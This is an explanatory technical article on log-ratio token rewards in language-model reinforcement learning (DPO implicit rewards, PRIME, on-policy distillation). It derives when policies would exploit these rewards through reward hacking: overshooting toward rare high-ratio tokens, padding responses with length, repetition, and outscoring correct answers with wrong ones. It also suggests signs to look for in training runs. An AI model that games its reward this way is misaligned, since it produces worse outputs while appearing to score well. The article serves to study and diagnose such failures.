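# How Language Models Exploit Log-Ratio Token Rewards During Reinforcement Learning

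## What log-ratio rewards are and how policies are trained on them

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Usually the score covers a whole response, but a log-ratio reward scores every token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing two language models. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the first model to its probability under the second. If the first model assigns the token a probability of 0.4 and the second assigns it 0.1, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is −1.39, and if they are equal, it is zero.

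Log-ratio rewards are used in training on human preferences, in training for mathematics and code, and in distillation, where one model learns from another. In each case, a token's reward is higher the more probable one model makes it relative to another. Training on these rewards is meant to produce better answers, but longer text, repetition or a handful of favoured words might also raise the total, and the definition of the reward doesn't rule them out.

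### Tokens, rollouts and advantages

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the prompt and the text so far, samples one, appends it, and repeats until it samples a special end token. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The environment is deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. A response sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout.

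Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected reward of its rollouts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, the paper that introduced a training method called PRIME, write the gradient as

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | y_<t) ]

where π_θ is the policy with weights θ, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. A_t is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. The usual recipe adds up the rewards from position t onward, sometimes discounting later ones by a factor γ, and subtracts a baseline b:

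A_t = Σ_{s≥t} γ^(s−t) r(y_s) − b

One common baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem and only one is right. An outcome verifier, a program that checks the final answer, gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the rest. The right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

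A whole-response reward is crude guidance. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that an advantage computed from such a reward assigns the same credit to every token. In a right answer, the decisive step and a pointless detour both get +1. In a wrong answer, hundreds of sound tokens are penalized along with the one mistake that spoiled it. Cui and colleagues add that such sparse rewards make training need more samples and can reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct result. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, was designed for step-by-step rewards, but Zhong and colleagues point out that common implementations attach the learned reward to the last token alone. The other tokens receive only a term for departing from a reference model.

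A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution directly, but its training labels take a lot of work to produce. One automatic method completes a solution several times from each intermediate step and counts how many completions succeed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 extra samples for each instruction. It is also unclear what the labels should record, since Cui and colleagues observe that a mistaken step can still help by ruling out a bad approach. Log-ratio rewards are attractive because they supply a number for every token without needing step labels.

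### Deriving the reward from DPO

The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed for training on human preferences without a separate reward model. They begin from the standard objective, in which a policy π should earn a high reward r while staying near a reference model π_ref, typically the model from which training starts:

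maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

So the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

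r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The optimal policy and the reference model determine the reward, up to the last term. That term can't be computed in practice, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and preference data consists of such comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train a language model π_θ directly, by increasing the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

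The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is now called an implicit reward, and the model in its numerator is called an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model instead predicts a score through an additional layer on top of the model's internal representations, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that some log-ratio can represent any reward function of the kind preference learning considers, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This result concerns what the form can express, and a badly trained π_θ still defines a log-ratio reward for the wrong goal.

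Everything so far concerns whole responses. The step to tokens is short. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t β log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

That much is arithmetic, and it leaves open whether the separate terms mean anything. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give an answer for the ideal case. If the numerator is the optimal policy for some token-level reward r, then the term for token a_t, written after text s_t, equals

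r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

V* is the value of an unfinished text, which is the total reward the optimal policy can expect from there on, taking the KL penalty into account. A token therefore earns its own reward plus the change it makes to this value. When the only real reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of an earlier token reflects only the change in value, which is close to what a teacher marking a proof line by line would want to know. The 2024 paper also relies on an older theorem that adding such differences in value to the reward does not change which policy is best.

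### Token rewards from right-or-wrong labels

DPO learns from pairs in which one response is preferred to the other. In mathematics and programming, the simpler and more natural label is whether a response is correct, and Yuan and colleagues showed that such labels are enough to train on without pairs. They define the score of a whole response as r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) and train π_θ on whole-response labels. With a cross-entropy loss, for example, training raises the log-ratio for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. Their training set held 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each.

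The token rewards then come free. Let q_t be the sum of the log-ratio terms up to and including token t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q_t = β log E[ exp( r_θ(y)/β ) ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the response from token t. So the running total is already a kind of forecast of the final score. The reward for a single token is the change in that forecast, q_t − q_{t−1}, which is just the token's own log-ratio times β. They call the result an implicit PRM.

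The proof starts from the fact that the exponential of r_θ(y)/β is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the full response. Averaging over the reference model's completions cancels its probabilities for those completions and leaves the other model's, which sum to one, so the result is the ratio for the text up to token t. The parameter β controls the type of average. As β grows very large, q_t approaches the plain average score of the completions, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the score of the best one. Yuan and colleagues argue that the plain average underrates promising partial solutions, because a weak model often fails to finish them, and that the best score overrates poor ones, because a single lucky completion can redeem them. They set β to 0.05, which would give the token in the opening example a reward of about 0.07.

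The identity holds for any two language models over the same tokens, even a pair that nobody has trained to judge anything, because the score being averaged is the model's own log-ratio, not the correctness of the answer. The token rewards therefore predict correct answers only to the extent that training has tied the log-ratio to correctness, including for unfinished responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out that training fits the total for finished responses, while the token rewards depend on scores for unfinished ones.

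### Which models go in the ratio

Zhong and colleagues were early users of the DPO log-ratio as a training reward. They trained a model with DPO, computed its log-ratio at every token, and used those values as rewards in PPO. PRIME puts an implicit PRM in the numerator and, by default, the initial policy in the denominator, though one variant uses the current policy instead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which concerns models that act over many steps, also puts the latest policy in the denominator.

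On-policy distillation uses a similar formula. A student model writes its own rollouts, and a teacher model scores each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* grades the student by the per-token reverse KL, the divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's on text the student wrote. In the variant that *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the most common, the computation uses only the token the student sampled. That token's advantage is log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes this as how much more likely the teacher is than the student to produce the token. Training reinforces tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does and suppresses those it considers less likely.

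A self-teacher removes the need for a separate model. *VASPO* (2026) describes a set-up in which a copy of the student evaluates the same text as the student, but with privileged information added to its input. That information can be a full solution to the problem, as in *AVSD* (2026), where the token's advantage is again the difference between its log-probabilities with and without the solution in the input.

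| Reward | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-derived (Zhong and colleagues) | model trained with DPO | model from which DPO training started |
| PRIME, fixed reference | implicit PRM | policy's starting point |
| PRIME, current policy as reference | implicit PRM | current policy |
| On-policy distillation | teacher | current policy (the student) |
| Self-teacher | student with extra information | current policy (the student without it) |

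In the last three rows, the reward takes the form of the token's log-probability under a scoring model minus its log-probability under the policy in training. If the scoring model is fixed, a token's reward shrinks as the policy makes that token more probable, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. A reward with a fixed denominator does not shrink in this way. However, PRIME credits a token with its own log-ratio and those of all the tokens after it, whereas distillation normally uses only the token's own.

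There is also an exact bridge between distillation and rewards with a fixed reference. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives it by adding and subtracting log π_ref inside the divergence:

KL( π_S ‖ π_T ) = KL( π_S ‖ π_ref ) − E[ log π_T − log π_ref ]

Minimizing the left side is therefore the same as maximizing a reward equal to the log-ratio of teacher to reference probabilities, with a KL penalty of equal weight. The reference can be any model that gives every token some probability. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) builds on this by letting the experimenter choose the reference and weight the reward more heavily than the penalty. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the same quantity differently. It treats the teacher's log-probability as the reward and the student's term as an entropy bonus for keeping the student's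 choices spread out. Both versions give the same update and use the teacher as an implicit reward model, so evidence about how distillation succeeds or breaks down is also evidence about log-ratio rewards.

### Reward hacking and the online-update claim

Reward hacking happens when a policy gets more reward without improving in the quality the reward was meant to measure. Zhong and colleagues describe it as exploiting a reward model's imperfections and present the KL penalty as the usual safeguard. Token-level rewards create more places where an error can go unnoticed. In its account of a method called PURE, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores.

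A frozen reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Examples are the DPO model of Zhong and colleagues and the usual distillation teacher. A reward model updated online keeps training on the policy's latest rollouts. An ordinary PRM would need new step labels throughout the run, but an implicit PRM needs only the right-or-wrong verdicts that the outcome verifier already produces. Self-teachers don't fit neatly into either category. If the copy of the student used as the teacher is refreshed during training, the numerator of the log-ratio changes, but it isn't corrected using verdicts on the new rollouts.

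In the PRIME paper, Cui and colleagues claim that training against a frozen reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, because the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. They say preventing this requires retraining the reward model during the run, on the policy's own rollouts and their outcome labels.

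## What the mathematics predicts a policy will exploit

Cui and colleagues' claim about frozen reward models is partly about where training leads if it runs long enough. For a log-ratio reward, that end point has an exact formula, which depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty and the choice of denominator. Under some settings the policy becomes a copy of the reward model, while under others it writes whatever has the most extreme ratio.

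### The optimum for a frozen reward

Let π_φ be the implicit reward model, and suppose that neither it nor the reference model changes during the run. Training multiplies the log-ratio by a weight β and charges for KL divergence from the reference model at a price α. (In the DPO derivation β was the price. From here on it is the weight on the reward.) The objective is

maximize β E[ log( π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − α KL( π ‖ π_ref )

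This is the objective behind DPO with a log-ratio in place of the reward, so the same solution applies: multiply the reference model's probability by exp(reward/α). Since the reward is itself a logarithm, the exponential undoes it:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(β/α)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contains a short proof for any fixed reward. The objective equals a constant minus α KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the only maximum. The proof requires that the models give positive probability to the same responses and that the normalizing sum is finite. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the optimum where it was, so only the ratio β/α matters. Call it k. The formula then becomes

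π* ∝ π_φ^k · π_ref^(1−k)

When k = 1, the reference model drops out and the optimum is π_φ itself. When k < 1, the optimum lies between the two models. When k > 1, the exponent on π_ref is negative, so a response gains probability for being unlikely under the reference model, and the policy overshoots the reward model. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest ratio, even if that response is rare under both models.

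*Learning beyond Teacher* derives the same result for distillation and splits the objective into two parts. Training with reward weight k and penalty weight 1 is equivalent to matching the teacher while also maximizing an extra reward of (k − 1) times the log-ratio. This extra reward is zero at k = 1. At any other value the choice of reference model matters, and above 1 the policy can gain reward from that model's errors. The paper warns that a large weight may lead the student to optimize toward peaks in the log-ratio that come from bias. Zhong and colleagues, whose method weights the DPO reward and the penalty separately, recommend keeping the DPO weight small so that this reward does not dominate.

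Recovering the reward model isn't necessarily a good result either. Yuan and colleagues tested how well their implicit reward models solved problems themselves on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. The model they started from solved 45.2% of the problems, but only 25.8% after DPO training. The DPO version was still, on average, their best reward model for picking correct answers out of several candidates. A policy that perfectly optimized that reward at k = 1 would have the same low accuracy.

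### A three-token example

Suppose the next token can only be A, B or C. The reward model assigns slightly less probability to A than the reference model does, and slightly more to B. It assigns C only 2%, but that is 20 times the probability the reference model assigns.

| Token | Reference | Reward model | Log-ratio | Optimum, k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 55.3% | 50% | 29.9% | 0.2% |
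| B | 0.399 | 0.48 | +0.18 | 44.2% | 48% | 41.4% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.02 | +3.00 | 0.5% | 2% | 28.7% | 99.3% |

Doubling the reward's weight raises C from 2% to about 29%, and doubling it again raises C to nearly 100%. The weights of 1.25 and 1.5 that *Learning beyond Teacher* tried in training would raise C to only about 4% and 8%.

The result also depends on how well the reference model estimates rare events. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, with the difference going to B, the optimum would still give C 2% at k = 1, but it would give C 80% at k = 2. Few people would notice this change by reading the reference model's samples, because C would almost never appear in either case.

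These results describe the end of training, which can take a long time to reach. For a policy that uses the standard softmax function, the expected update to a token's raw score is the token's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start of the run, when the policy equals the reference model and the average reward is −0.033, the expected updates are −0.090 for A, +0.087 for B and +0.003 for C. B's update is almost 30 times C's, even though C's reward is far larger, because the policy samples C only once in a thousand tries. The policy therefore first learns the mild and probably sensible preference for B over A. A short run might end before C's probability has grown noticeably, and its samples would then look fine.

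### When longer text earns more

A response's total reward is a sum over its tokens, so every additional token adds a term. The sign of that term, on average, depends on which model's text it appears in. If the reward model writes the text, the expected reward per token is

Σ_v π_φ(v) log( π_φ(v) / π_ref(v) ) = KL( π_φ ‖ π_ref )

which can't be negative. On text from the reference model it is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_φ), which can't be positive. Another way to see the second result is an identity in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026): when the model in the denominator does the sampling, the ratio averages exactly 1. The average logarithm of such a ratio is at most zero.

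In the example, the two values are +0.057 on the reward model's text and −0.033 on the reference model's. If every position had these values, the totals over 1,000 tokens would be +57 and −33 with β = 1, or +2.9 and −1.6 with the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues use. Even at the lower β, both totals are larger in magnitude than the reward of 1 that an outcome verifier gives a correct answer.

A policy usually starts as the reference model, so longer responses reduce its reward at first. As it shifts towards the tokens that the reward model favours, the reduction shrinks and eventually becomes a gain. For the optima between k = 0 and k = 1, this change happens at about k = 0.57. C's share is still only 0.6% at that point, so longer responses can increase reward before the policy degenerates.

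These figures leave out the KL penalty, which also accumulates token by token. When the policy equals the reward model, the penalty per token is α KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref) and the reward is β KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref). With equal weights they cancel exactly. More generally, one more position multiplies the optimum's weight on a response by

Z(k) = Σ_v π_φ(v)^k · π_ref(v)^(1−k)

summed over the tokens that could fill the position. In the example Z is 0.99 at k = 0.5, exactly 1 at k = 1, and 1.39 at k = 2. A factor of 1.39 per token compounds very quickly. If the two models agree about when to stop, 100 extra positions multiply the weight by more than 10^14, and the optimum at k = 2 runs to whatever length limit the experimenter has set. At k = 0.5 the same 100 positions multiply it by 0.36, which is a mild preference for stopping. After the penalty, then, extra length is profitable at the optimum only if the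 reward outweighs the penalty.

This also qualifies the three-token table, which assumes that all three tokens lead to equally valuable continuations. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the general rule for a student that learns from several teachers at once, whose optimum is a similar product of powers. A token's probability at that optimum is proportional to the product of the teachers' probabilities for it, each raised to a power, times a value that sums over everything that could follow. With k above 1, a harmless-looking token can therefore gain probability because it keeps the response going. "However" and "let me check" would be natural candidates, though the formula alone doesn't show which words would gain.

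### A denominator that follows the policy

Now replace the fixed reference model in the denominator with the current policy π_θ. The expected reward per token becomes

Σ_v π_θ(v) log( π_φ(v) / π_θ(v) ) = −KL( π_θ ‖ π_φ )

The expected reward is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the policy matches the reward model. In the example, C's reward is log(0.02/share). It starts at 3.0, falls to zero when C's share reaches 2%, and would be −2.7 at a share of 29%, so the incentive to increase C's share ends at 2%.

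With a frozen denominator, getting this result requires an explicit penalty of equal weight. With the current policy as denominator, the reward already includes that penalty, and a larger β cannot weaken it because β multiplies the whole log-ratio. A policy trained only on this reward has no incentive to overshoot, but it can still copy the reward model's faults, including any bad behavior to which π_φ gives high probability.

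The effect of length also differs. The expected reward per token is never positive, even late in the run, so longer responses have lower expected totals for as long as the two models disagree. The expected reward starts at −33 per 1,000 tokens, the same as with a fixed denominator, then rises towards zero and stays there.

### Three ways to credit tokens

Whether a policy responds to these totals depends on what the algorithm puts into each token's advantage. *GR-OPD* (2026) analyses PRIME's rule of summing later rewards for the case where the current policy is the denominator. It splits the gradient of the whole-response divergence into a part that lowers divergence at the current position and a part that steers the policy towards texts on which later divergence will be lower. Summing later rewards gives both parts and, on average, the exact gradient.

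The sum therefore carries the full incentive on length. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this form of credit as having an "inherent length bias" and high variance. The argument above implies that the bias is towards shorter text for a policy-denominator reward like that paper's, and towards longer text for a frozen denominator with a weak penalty once the policy has moved far enough. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) quotes worst-case variance bounds that grow with the fourth power of length for whole-response estimates and with the square for token-by-token ones. Doubling the length multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 4.

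Summed credit steers the policy towards low divergence, so it can also encourage repetition, even if neither model was trained to favour it. When a response starts to repeat a phrase, both models may be nearly certain of the next word, which puts the log-ratio close to zero. That is still higher than the −0.033 that an ordinary token receives on average early in the run.

Dividing the total reward by the response's length removes the direct reward for length. A response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 get the same score if both average 0.057 per token. But averaging creates other incentives, because a new token raises the average only if its reward is above the current average. One C among nine tokens of zero reward gives an average of 0.3, and 90 more zero-reward tokens lower it to 0.03, so the policy does best by keeping such a response short. If the total is negative, padding with zero-reward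 tokens raises the average. With a total of −3, growing from 10 tokens to 100 raises it from −0.3 to −0.03.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared summed and length-averaged log-ratios for choosing which partial responses to extend, without training a policy on them. The version that worked best divides each token's log-ratio by the token's position in the response, then adds the results. If every token's log-ratio were 0.057, this score would reach about 0.43 after 1,000 tokens, compared with 57 for the plain sum.

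Averaging the rewards is different from averaging the losses. In one variant in *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), each token's advantage is its own log-ratio, so no token gets credit for what comes after it. Averaging within a response happens only when the losses are combined, which gives a token in a 100-token response ten times the influence of one in a 1,000-token response.

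The usual distillation rule credits each token only with its own reward, which *Learning beyond Teacher* notes is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves that this rule follows the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ) at the token's position. Differentiating the divergence gives two terms. The first is the expected product of the log-ratio and the gradient of the token's log-probability. The second is the sum of the gradients of all the token probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one. An algorithm can therefore treat the log-ratio as a constant, even though it depends on the policy.

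Under this rule, the number of later tokens has no effect on the update. The update affects length only through the end token, whose probability moves towards the value that the reward model gives it on the same text. However, the update doesn't discourage a token that leads to bad text later on. The rule also doesn't prevent overshooting. With a frozen denominator and no penalty, the policy still drifts towards the highest-ratio token at each position. Responses get shorter if the end token has the highest ratio early on, and they don't end if it never has the highest ratio.

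### Adding a log-ratio to an outcome reward

PRIME and several related methods combine log-ratio token rewards with an outcome verifier. Reinforcement learning has a precise theory of when additional rewards speed up learning without changing the goal.

The central result is a theorem from a 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on which *From r to Q* relies. Suppose every state s has a score Φ(s), called its potential, and each step earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This addition leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of potential. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the problem.

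The theorem works because the potentials cancel. With γ = 1, the changes in potential along a path add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every response to a prompt, but the final one may differ. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible goals. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With no discounting and a starting potential of zero, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to go to the worthless goal. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

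Log-ratio rewards have exactly this form and exactly this problem. The potential is Yuan and colleagues' running total q_t. But the potential of a finished response is its entire log-ratio, which is rarely zero. Adding the token rewards to an outcome reward R therefore gives each response

R(y) + β log( π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

With β = 0.05, no penalty and a frozen denominator, a wrong answer outscores a right one if its total log-ratio is more than 20 higher. Seven tokens like C would be enough, as would about 350 extra tokens at the reward model's average of +0.057 each.

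Adding π_φ's log-ratio to the outcome reward does no harm if π_φ is the exact KL-penalized optimum for that reward, as in the DPO derivation, because the addition only scales the reward up. Real reward models are not exact optima, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that a partly trained model's log-ratios need not be consistent with any set of values.

Zhong and colleagues tested the correction that follows from Grześ's analysis. In one version of their method, they subtracted the response's whole DPO log-ratio at the last token, so that the total reward was again an ordinary reward model's score. This version had a length-controlled win rate of 27.5% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.0% for the full method. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 19.2%, compared with 20.3% for the full method, after an adjustment for style. When they instead gave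 the entire log-ratio as a reward at the end of the response, the scores were 21.1% and 13.1%. Most of the benefit in their runs evidently came from the timing of the reward. They also mention that a separate whole-response score helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short, as one would expect if the log-ratio total is a poor guide to length.

Replacing the denominator with the current policy changes the optimum again. The objective becomes the expected outcome reward minus β KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ), an ordinary penalized objective in which the reward model plays the part of the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution for any reward and reference, which here is

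π*(y|x) ∝ π_φ(y|x) · exp( R(y)/β )

With β = 0.05, a correct answer's probability under π_φ is multiplied by e^20, or nearly 500 million, relative to a wrong answer's. If the reward model gave correct answers any appreciable probability, the policy would almost always answer correctly, and it would choose among correct answers in the same proportions as the reward model. The policy could not gain without limit here by changing the length of its answers or using rare tokens.

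*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the shaping theorem also requires the discount in the shaping term to match the one used for adding up rewards. Crediting each token only with its own reward sets the reward discount to zero. A matching shaping term would then be −Φ(s), which is the same for every possible next token and can't affect the choice. The log-ratio does affect the choice because it also contains the next state's potential.

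The theorem's usual form also assumes a fixed potential, whereas PRIME retrains its reward model during the run. *Length Value Model* (2026) discusses shaping with a learned predictor of remaining length and notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes with the policy. Grześ, however, cites work showing that changing potentials are acceptable under mild conditions. This disagreement is probably secondary for PRIME, because an uncorrected final potential already breaks the guarantee.

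Grześ also recalls that researchers needed such a theorem because agents given a bonus for reaching some area learned to leave and come back, collecting it each time. Potentials prevent this in a maze, since a loop ends at the same potential where it began. A text never returns to an earlier state, because each repetition makes it longer, so the running total can rise with every pass. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour long episodes and delayed stopping.

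### What to look for in training runs

The most direct test is to compare how often a policy uses a token with how often the reward model would use it on the same text. If the reward acts as a distillation target, the policy's rate should level off at the reward model's. A rate well above that suggests overshooting. Overshooting should occur with frozen denominators and weak penalties, appear late in training, grow steeply with the reward's weight, and affect tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

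With summed credit, a frozen denominator and a weak penalty, response length should fall or hold steady early and then grow. When the policy is the denominator and each token is credited only with its own reward, the formulas do not reward length. If responses still grow in such a run, the most likely causes are that the reward model assigns a low probability to stopping on the student's text and that training gives no signal about later consequences. Repetition in such a run would need a similar explanation, because the argument about near-zero rewards requires summed credit.

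The mathematics only partly supports the claim that a frozen reward model must eventually fail. With a frozen denominator and no penalty, exploiting the reward is optimal, and retraining helps only if verdicts on new rollouts lower the ratio for the exploited text. But a penalty at least as strong as the reward, or a denominator that follows the policy, removes the incentive to overshoot even without retraining. If runs with those safeguards collapse as often as runs without them, something other than the optimum of the reward is causing the failures.

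## Tests of log-ratio reward models on fixed responses

The formulas so far take the reward model's probabilities as given, so they don't show whether those probabilities rank good text above bad. The easiest way to test this doesn't involve the policy. The experimenter collects pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and scores both with the reward model. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher, and guessing gives 50%.

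By 2024 several groups had found that log-ratio rewards trained with DPO do worse than explicit reward models in tests on fixed responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported accuracies of 78%, 62% and 57% on three preference datasets, compared with 80%, 70% and 62% for explicit models. DPO also lengthened the outputs on all three. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that the two kinds of model did about equally well on held-out data from the training source, where the explicit model won 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the explicit model won more than 90%, and the log-ratio model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. They also used each model to label new preference pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit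 model and to 11.1% with the log-ratio model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that length alone predicted the log-ratio best in small models and in models that training had kept close to the reference model.

The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model can be almost identical. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both from the same language models, on the same preference pairs, with the same loss. The models differed only in how they computed the reward. The explicit model computes a weighted sum of the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network derives from the finished response, while the implicit model adds up token log-ratios. The researchers conclude that this difference makes the implicit reward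 depend more on which words a response uses and less on what it means.

### How training on one wording changes the reward of another

Their analysis follows a single training step. The step uses a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the question is how it changes the reward of some other response ȳ. To get a readable answer, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training adjusts only the final layer. For an explicit model, the change in reward is then proportional to

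⟨ h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ⟩

where h is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. Such representations tend to encode meaning. If ȳ is a paraphrase of the chosen response, its reward should therefore rise, even if the two have no words in common.

For an implicit model, the change is proportional to

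Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁺) ⟨h_k, h⁺_l⟩ − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁻) ⟨h_k, h⁻_l⟩

The sums pair every position k in ȳ with every position l in a training response, and each h is now the representation of the text before that position. The new ingredient is the coefficient ρ, which depends on whether the tokens match. For a training response v, it equals

ρ_kl(v) = 1[ȳ_k = v_l] − q_l(ȳ_k) − p_k(v_l) + Σ_w p_k(w) q_l(w)

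Here p_k is the model's next-token distribution at position k of ȳ, and q_l is its distribution at position l of v. The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they are the same, ρ is positive, and the implicit model behaves like the explicit one. When they differ, ρ can be negative, and is most likely to be when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as with synonyms. A similar context increases the inner product and therefore the loss of reward.

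Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and a training step favors "yes" over "no". The table below shows the probabilities the model gives four possible answers before the step. The last column is the ρ for "yes" minus the ρ for "no", which is the change in reward up to a common positive factor.

| Answer | Probability | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
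| yes | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| no | 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls. The step raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no", and doesn't change those of "certainly" and "nope". Because probabilities must add up to one and "yes" started with more probability than "no", the probability of every other answer falls. The model also can't rank "certainly" above "nope", because both lose exactly 0.40.

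Razin and colleagues prove a theorem based on this tie. It assumes fixed hidden representations and training responses that are one token long. Both kinds of model must be able to fit the training pairs perfectly, the learning rate must be small enough, and training must start from the reference model. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training responses. Under these conditions, both models reach perfect accuracy on the training set, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good its representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks every test pair correctly that the widest-margin dividing line between the chosen and rejected training examples ranks correctly.

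The proof for the implicit model uses the fact that each token has its own row of weights in the final layer. If a token is never a training response, the gradient for its row is zero, so the row doesn't change. The token's log-ratio then changes only through the normalization that all tokens share, which cancels when the model compares two such tokens.

These assumptions are narrow. Real responses reuse most of the same common words, and real training changes the representations. Razin and colleagues note that dropping the assumption of fixed representations adds hard-to-interpret terms that depend on the network's architecture, so experiments are needed to test whether the effect survives. The theorem also doesn't rule out generalization to new prompts. As they point out, Im and Li proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalize well to new prompts if the responses stay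 the same.

### Agreement in other words

The first experiment is close to the theoretical setting, except that training updates all the weights. It uses prompts from the Persona dataset that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models as explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, then tested them on those prompts and 40 others. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on the new prompts.

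Then they reworded the agreeing responses as sentences like "My response would be certainly" and the disagreeing ones as sentences like "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β, from 0.005 to 0.1, gave similar results.

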